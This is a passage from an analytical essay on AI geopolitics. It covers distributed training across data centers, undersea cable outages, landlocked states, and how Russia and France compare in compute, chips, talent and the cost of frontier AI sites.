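Here *M* is the number of sites, θ_start is the shared model at the beginning of the round, and θₘ is site *m*'s copy at the end. Communicating once every *H* steps cuts the traffic by a factor of *H*, but the copies drift apart between communications. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight reduced quality as much as cutting training compute by a third.

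Google DeepMind's newer version loses less. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes training a model of 12 billion parameters across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods could over such links. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198.

The method also copes well with broken links because a central program combines whatever updates arrive without waiting for missing sites. A cut cable would stop one site's contribution but not the run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that, with simulated failures among 1.2 million chips, eight separate groups spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional cluster that continues without failed chips. Model quality matched that of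 ordinary training at sizes up to 9 billion parameters. V3 has 75 times as many, and no one has published a frontier model trained this way.

Volunteers have also trained models over the ordinary internet. The largest of these is Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, and participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, found that it performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023. By the earlier formula for training arithmetic, training it took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth as many as the largest runs of 2025.

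Avraham and colleagues split a model differently, giving each participant only some of its layers. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most using consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model at 63 percent of a data center's efficiency. This approach has also worked between continents. In *Subspace Networks* (2025), 64 small chips in North America, Europe and Asia used compression to train an 8-billion-parameter model as fast as chips in one region could. Without compression, they were 13 times slower.

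Epoch AI thinks such networks could in principle train frontier models, but doubts that they will gather enough chips this decade. A state with few chips therefore gains little from these methods. They are more useful to a state with plenty of chips but no single site that can power them all.

Part of training is easier to spread across data centers. After a model has learned from text, developers have it attempt many problems and reward the good attempts. Those attempts can happen anywhere that has a recent copy of the model. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a system that updates copies in a second data center. Only the first pair of chips there waits about 2.5 seconds for the long-distance transfer, and the rest copy from their neighbors. Distance will matter less as developers spend more of their compute on this stage.

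### What happened when cables failed

On 6 September 2025 something cut several cables in the Red Sea near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Fortune (2025) names SMW4 and IMEWE, which link South Asia to Europe, and Techzine (2025) adds FALCON. Internet connections slowed in India, Pakistan, the UAE, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Yemen's Houthi movement, which had been attacking ships in the Red Sea, denied responsibility, and a cable industry body suspected that a ship's anchor had cut the cables.

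When cables in the Red Sea were cut, Microsoft's cloud service slowed but kept working, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft warns of latency as Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet* (2025). By the next day the company had rerouted its traffic and called the problem resolved, The Maritime Executive (2025) reports. Repairs to the cables were expected to take weeks or months, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Red Sea Cable Cuts Disrupt Connectivity and Expose Global Infrastructure Risks* (2025). After an earlier accident there broke three cables in February 2024, ships needed about five months to fix the first, partly because they had to get permission to work off Yemen during a civil war.

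Places with few cables fare much worse than India and Pakistan did in 2025, when both had other routes. Taiwan's Matsu Islands, close to the Chinese coast, have about 14,000 residents and relied on two cables to Taiwan's main island. In February 2023 both broke within a week. Taiwanese officials blamed a Chinese fishing boat and a Chinese cargo ship but found no proof that either had done it on purpose. With almost no other routes, the islands had to share a weak radio link until a ship finished the repairs at the end of March.

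War can also stop new cables. Meta's 2Africa project is a planned 45,000-kilometre system around Africa, and its Pearls extension would connect the Gulf states, Iraq, Pakistan and India. In March 2026 Alcatel Submarine Networks, the French company laying the extension, suspended work, saying the Iran war had made it unsafe (MEA Tech Watch, *2Africa Pearls deployment on hold as ASN cites force majeure*, 2026). Its ship was stuck in the Saudi port of Dammam, according to Total Telecom. The main ring around Africa was mostly complete by then, but Gulf Times reports that conflict had already delayed another section.

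The pause leaves the Gulf with fewer routes than it had planned, which matters for the UAE because it hopes to sell compute abroad. But the UAE has a coast outside the strait, on the Gulf of Oman, where many of its cables land. Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar have no such coast, so their cables must pass through the strait or cross a neighbor by land.

### Are landlocked states at a disadvantage?

Marshall's claim is weak when applied to building models. Some of the largest AI sites are hundreds of kilometres inland, including OpenAI's in Abilene, SpaceXAI's in Memphis and Huawei's at Horinger. At Epoch AI's prices, a fiber line costs about $60,000 per kilometre, so 1,000 kilometres would cost $60 million, about 0.2% of Abilene's capital cost. That distance would add only ten milliseconds to a round trip. Good connections are not enough either, since Egypt lies on most of the routes between Europe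 and Asia and has no developer near the frontier.

The United States has 96 active cables and 34 more planned, nearly a third of all announced projects worldwide. This is weak support for Marshall because the causation probably runs mostly the other way, with companies laying cables to places that already have data centers and customers. China passes the twelve-month test although its international cables come ashore in only a handful of places.

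Marshall is closer to the truth about using AI, especially in poor countries. A landlocked state has to buy passage for its data through neighboring countries, which can charge a lot or let the line fail. Switzerland and Austria have many competing routes, but Chad and Niger have far fewer. TelecomDrive (2026) reports that the ITU's advisory body wants more varied routes for landlocked developing countries and small islands. Even so, text conversations with a model need so little capacity that a modest satellite link could carry those of a government or a hospital, as long as officials kept video from using up the capacity.

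### Builders and renters

If every ocean cable to the United States failed, its developers would lose their foreign customers, but training would continue on domestic networks. Developers could still send finished models abroad by satellite, though slowly. Two terabytes would take about 22 hours over a link of 200 megabits per second.

Companies that train their models on chips rented abroad would lose control of a training run while the cables were down. The chips would keep working, and the companies could retrieve the model later, so a brief outage would delay them by at most a few weeks. The American licensing rule is a bigger threat than cable damage to Chinese developers, who rent about a third of their compute abroad.

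A state that only rents finished models is the most exposed to cable failure, because its hospitals, banks and offices would lose access at once if it had no backup link. Cruzes distinguishes legal control of an AI system from the practical ability to keep it running. Such a state may have strict data laws but no practical control. The foreign supplier or its government could also end the service, and extra cable routes would not prevent that.

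Storing an open-weight model at home protects against both. One server with eight Nvidia B300s has about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory, just enough to hold a trillion-parameter model. It could serve only a limited number of people, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. For a state without its own developer, that is a small loss compared with having no model. The state must buy the server and download the model before the cable breaks.

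## Russia and France: resources compared with results

Russia and France train plenty of their own AI researchers, while the Gulf states have energy and money but must hire most of theirs from abroad. Both countries have large electricity supplies and cool regions, and neither has an advanced fab. Russia has far more land, gas and minerals, and it holds most of the region that Mackinder expected to dominate the world. If resources determined who builds frontier AI, Russia would be well ahead of France.

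| | Russia | France |
|---|---|---|
| Land area | 17.1 million km² | 0.55 million km² |
| Population | 144 million | 69 million |
| Economic output, 2025 | $2.5 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | about 1,200 TWh | about 540 TWh |
| Known AI compute | about 1,600 H100-equivalents in five machines from before the war in Ukraine | about 35,000 in one data center that Mistral financed in 2026 |

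### Russian power and Russian chips

Russia has about 270 gigawatts of generating capacity and produces more electricity than any country except China, the United States and India. This attracts companies whose main cost is electricity. So many Bitcoin miners moved to the Irkutsk region of Siberia for its dams and long winters that the government restricted mining there to protect the grid. But in a large AI data center, the chips cost many times more than the power.

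Few AI chips are known to be in Russia. Sber, the state-owned bank that leads Russian AI, built two supercomputers, in 2019 and 2021, and the internet company Yandex built three in 2021. The five machines have roughly 4,500 Nvidia A100s and 1,200 older V100s, with the combined computing power of about 1,600 H100s, and would draw less than 10 megawatts. OpenAI's Abilene campus has more than 600 times as much compute.

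The United States and its allies cut off Russia's supply of advanced chips after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), describes Russia's AI supercomputers as pre-war machines, but Russia must also have access to newer chips. Sber's entry on MERA, a Russian-language test, lists 32 H100s, which Nvidia began shipping only after the invasion. Sber also reports training its GigaChat 3.5 Ultra model entirely with 8-bit numbers, which the A100, a pre-war chip, has no circuits to multiply efficiently. Sber probably smuggled or rented the newer chips, though no outsider knows how many.

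Imports of GPU servers without the manufacturer's consent used to number in the thousands but have fallen sharply, according to CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026). In October, CNews reported that a government working group wanted to allow foreign AI chips in sensitive state systems because no Russian ones exist. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, went to China in May to ask for its best chips, but the talks were inconclusive, a person familiar with them told Reuters. Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand in China.

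Kazakhstan is landlocked, lies in Mackinder's Heartland and has an economy about an eighth the size of Russia's. In October a Kazakh financial group, Freedom Holding, said it was ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At eight chips per server, 300 of them would equal about 6,000 H100s, nearly four times Russia's known pre-war stock. Kazakhstan can place the order because it is not under the US sanctions that apply to Russia.

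Power has become a problem in Russia too. Putin told Sber's annual AI conference in November that shortages of electricity, grids and components were holding AI back. In October, Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex data centers that held about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Full repairs could take six months, and Yandex permanently lost about 3 percent of the affected customer data. Putin has since signed a decree that lets companies use data centers abroad if the security services agree. Cheap drones can reach at least part of Russia's interior, which Mackinder valued because no navy could reach it.

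### How far behind are Sber and Yandex?

In September, Gref estimated that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, which were about as far behind American ones. He blamed the lack of compute, which limits how many experiments researchers can run in parallel (Компьютерра's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026)). His estimate would put Russia right at the twelve-month line.

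The test results suggest a longer lag. Sber compares GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, a 432-billion-parameter model released this year, with DeepSeek's V3.2 from December 2025. Their averages across 15 tests are almost equal, 60.1 against 61.0, but several of the tests are in Russian, where Sber has an advantage. On Terminal-Bench 2, which measures how well a model completes command-line tasks, GigaChat scored 13 and DeepSeek 29.

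Sber also tested GigaChat on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in published software for models to fix, and it fixed 42.6 percent. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored about 53 percent with the same simple test program. That puts the Russian model more than a year behind on this test.

On 26 November Sber released GigaChat 4, which it says can work unattended for several hours. According to ПРАЙМ's *Сбербанк представил новую языковую модель GigaChat 4* (2026), the model ranks among the world's leading open models in Sber's comparison. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, so Russia would pass if outside testers confirmed that ranking. But it would be a very large jump from GigaChat 3.5, and a developer's own launch comparison is weak evidence.

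Yandex is harder to classify, partly because it started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the published parameters of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* describes this reliance on Chinese work as a general pattern. Sber trains GigaChat's parameters itself, but the model uses a memory-saving method that DeepSeek invented and published.

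Russia was also behind before the sanctions. In June 2022 Yandex published YaLM, a model with 100 billion parameters trained for 65 days on 800 A100s. It was one of the largest open models at the time, but OpenAI had described GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, two years earlier. Until 2022, Yandex could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford, so export controls cannot explain that part of the lag.

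### Copying chips in Zelenograd

The Soviet Union had every mineral that a chip industry needs, and its physicists were among the best in the world. Zhores Alferov of Leningrad shared the 2000 Nobel Prize in Physics with Jack Kilby, who had built the first integrated circuit at Texas Instruments. From 1962 the government built Zelenograd, a city for chipmaking, on the edge of Moscow.

Miller's *Chip War* describes how Alexander Shokin, the Soviet minister in charge of electronics, received a Texas Instruments chip that a Soviet student had brought home from the United States. Shokin ordered his engineers to copy it exactly within three months. Copying became Soviet policy, and the KGB supplied stolen chips and later stolen machines.

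The policy limited how close the Soviet Union could get. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, and a copy takes *L* years to reach production, then the copier's chips will always have fewer transistors, by a factor of

2^(*L*/2)

With a five-year delay, the factor is about 5.7. Stealing the next chip restarts the wait without shortening it.

*L* stayed long because a finished chip shows its circuit but not the temperatures, chemicals and machine settings used to make it. Soviet chemicals were also often too impure. Because the armed forces were the main customer, the plants made few wafers for few buyers and had less chance to learn from defects, as TSMC did. Western governments restricted exports of chipmaking machines at the time, so this isn't a clean test of Soviet institutions. But Taiwan, which had few minerals and started its chip industry more than a decade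 later, overtook the Soviet Union by making chips that customers around the world wanted to buy.

Zelenograd still has Russia's main chipmaker, Mikron. Its most advanced process, at 90 nanometres, is about twenty years old.

Copying works better in AI than it did in chips. DeepSeek published its methods and Alibaba published its models' parameters, so a Russian developer can start from both within days.

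### The people and companies that left

Yandex named its largest supercomputer after Alexey Chervonenkis, who worked with Vladimir Vapnik in Moscow on the mathematics of how many examples a machine needs to learn reliably. Their theory is still standard. Vapnik moved to Bell Labs in New Jersey around 1990 and did his best-known practical work there.

Russia's steady loss of IT specialists accelerated after it invaded Ukraine. Its digital development minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 had left the country that year, roughly a tenth of the industry. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to local investors for about $5 billion. That price included the discount of at least half that Moscow requires of sellers from countries it considers unfriendly.

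Yandex's former parent company kept a data center in Finland and renamed itself Nebius. It is led by Yandex's co-founder, Arkady Volozh, and many of its engineers came from Yandex. In 2025 it signed a contract to supply Microsoft with $17.4 billion of AI computing power. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, argues that no company based in Russia could win such a deal, because of sanctions and because no global corporation would let Russian agencies see its clients' data. The Finnish site is a few hundred kilometres from St. Petersburg and has much the same climate. Nebius supplies chips and doesn't train frontier models, but of the cases in this subject, it comes closest to moving a company across a border and leaving the rest unchanged.

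Kiselev thinks weak property rights and the lack of independent courts matter most. He recalls a 2016 panel in St. Petersburg where the MIT historian Loren Graham told Russian officials, "You want the milk without the cow." Kiselev also shows how little capital Russian companies could raise. In 2020 the stock market was worth 45 percent of annual output, compared with 80 percent in China and 195 percent in the United States. Russia's market for AI software was worth about $318 million in 2025, according to IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*, or 1 percent of the capital cost of the Abilene campus.

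Kiselev goes too far in claiming that countries ruled by a small circle always stagnate technologically, since China is ruled that way and has not stagnated. Differences in market size and access to investors are a better explanation. China's private companies could grow large in a huge market and raise money from investors at home and abroad, while Russia's had a smaller market and then lost most of their foreign investors at once.

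### France's surplus electricity

France has little oil or gas. After the 1973 oil shock, its government decided to build nuclear reactors quickly. The 57 now in service have about 63 gigawatts of capacity and produce around two-thirds of the country's electricity. France closed its last uranium mine in 2001 and imports its fuel, some of it from Kazakhstan. It has fewer energy resources than Russia, but a political decision gave it the surplus electricity that AI companies want.

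In 2024 France exported 89 TWh more electricity than it imported, enough to run ten one-gigawatt campuses. The surplus is not available at every hour, because many French homes have electric heating and demand jumps in cold weather. It also varies from year to year. In 2022 France had to shut many reactors to check for cracked pipes, and became a net importer for the first time in more than 40 years.

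President Emmanuel Macron used the surplus to attract investors to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where companies and foreign funds pledged €109 billion. The state utility EDF offered land beside existing high-voltage lines, which shortens the wait for a connection. The largest project involving Mistral is a 1.4-gigawatt campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris, backed by Abu Dhabi's MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia. They planned to start building in the second half of 2026 and open the first part in 2028. If the whole campus ran at full power all year, it would use about 14 percent of the 2024 surplus.

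### Mistral, about a year behind

Three French researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Arthur Mensch came from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta's Paris laboratory, where they had helped build Meta's first Llama models. American companies had opened laboratories in Paris to hire graduates of French universities, who learned to train large models there.

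Mistral's first large model, released in February 2024, scored 81 percent on a widely used knowledge test. GPT-4 had scored 86 percent eleven months earlier. In December 2025 Mistral released Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. At launch it placed sixth among open models in a public ranking based on users' votes. The best open models then trailed the frontier by several months, so Mistral Large 3 was probably about a year behind.

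Mistral does better in programming. Devstral 2, a coding model released the same month, scored 72.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 72.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in May. The two developers used different setups, but a gap of about seven months on this test would put France well inside the line. On general ability, France is so close to the line that the result may depend on which test is used.

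Investors had put a little under €3 billion into Mistral by September 2025, about a tenth of the cost of the Abilene campus. ASML provided €1.3 billion of it, for a stake of about 11 percent. The investment connects Europe's most important chokepoint to its best-known AI developer, but it doesn't get Mistral any chips. ASML sells its machines to TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors, and Mistral buys those from Nvidia like other customers. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data center at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, equivalent to about 35,000 H100s.

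Colossus 2 has about 43 times as much compute, which implies a delay of more than three years under the earlier formula, with compute growing 3.3-fold a year. Mistral's models are only about a year behind. Russia's known machines would imply a delay of nearly six years, which is also far longer than the lag in its models, even allowing for chips that Sber hasn't disclosed. Some of what offset part of China's chip shortage, such as learning from published methods and gathering chips for a single run, helps here too. These savings shortened China's delay by about six months and seem to shorten it by two years or more for developers further back. They may not last, since the leading American developers publish little about their methods.

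### What separates them, and what neither has

France has easier access than Russia to chips, foreign capital and researchers. The United States has never kept Nvidia's chips from France, so French developers can buy as many as they can pay for, while Russian developers must smuggle or rent them, whatever their budget. Mistral's early investors included the American firms Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz, while Sber and Yandex can no longer raise money in the West. French researchers also leave for California, but they can come back, and foreign companies can open laboratories in Paris.

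These three differences come from alliances, laws and a war that Russia started. Finland shares a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia, yet it joined NATO in 2023 and hosts Nebius's chips. This counts against the determinist argument that alliances follow the map because France lies behind a row of friendly states while Russia has long, open borders. The clearly geographic differences are gas, minerals, Siberian cold and land, and all favor Russia. Being close to Ukraine hurts Russia only because of the war.

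Neither Russia nor France has a company that designs competitive training accelerators, a fab that could make them, or a maker of high-bandwidth memory. France's most advanced large fab, at Crolles near Grenoble, makes chips for cars and industry. France was once a leader in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI now describes its role in AI clusters as marginal. Both states also lack a company like Microsoft or Google that can pay for data centers with profits from an older business. France also pays pensions mostly from current workers' contributions, so it lacks the large pension funds that supply much of American venture capital.

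France depends on the United States in other ways too. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of their total value, and 56 percent of the value of those meant for AI. The data end in 2024 and come from public announcements. More than a third of the value has no identified operator, so the American share could be higher. American law can compel these companies to hand over data wherever they store it. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without France's consent.

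### The argument from scale

Determinists can make a stronger case from national scale than from gas fields. The two leaders are both continental states with very large populations and home markets, and neither France nor Russia matches them in population or market size. Gaidar Institute's *The U.S. and China have formed a duopoly* quotes Kirill Chernovol, a researcher at the Moscow institute, who thinks most countries cannot compete because generative AI needs such large investments in computing power. He hopes that Russia can join a second tier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

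The argument depends on fixed costs. Training a model costs the same whether ten million people use it or a billion, so the burden on a country falls as its economy grows. The table divides the cost of a site by each country's economic output in 2025. The first column uses the cost of OpenAI's Abilene campus, and the second uses the $200 billion that Pilz and colleagues projected for the hardware of the largest system in 2030.

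| | Abilene, $31 billion | Projected 2030 system, $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| European Union | 0.15% | 0.9% |
| China | 0.16% | 1% |
| India | 0.8% | 5% |
| France | 0.9% | 6% |
| Russia | 1.2% | 8% |

France could pay for a campus like Abilene if it wanted one badly enough, but the 2030 system would cost more than France's whole reactor fleet did, even adjusted for inflation. Scale also matters more than it used to. In 2023 the UAE, with about ten million people, could rent enough chips to come within a year of the frontier. If the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, each year fewer states will be able to come that close.

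The scale that matters is the money one company can raise and the customers it can reach, not its country's territory. Software companies can find both money and customers abroad. Russia is the largest country by area, and Canada, Brazil and Australia are also vast, but none of them leads in AI. India has more people than China but no developer near the frontier.

The European Union is the hardest case for the view that physical chokepoints determine which states can build frontier AI. Its economy is slightly larger than China's, its population of 450 million is larger than America's, and its member states abolished tariffs between themselves decades ago. Yet its best developer has had to work with a tenth of the money behind one American data center campus. The EU has 27 sets of company law and 27 capital markets, and its governments prefer to support their own national firms.

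Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) argued that peninsulas and mountain ranges helped keep Europe divided into rival states, while great rivers and a smoother coast made China easier to unite. This may explain why the EU has 27 governments, but it can't explain why most of them share a currency but not a single capital market, since mountains don't obstruct trade in shares any more than they obstruct a shared currency. The European Commission has proposed pooling public and private money for a few "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. If the chips were B300s, each gigafactory would equal about 250,000 H100s, a sixth of Colossus 2 today. All the chips would probably be American designs made in Taiwan.
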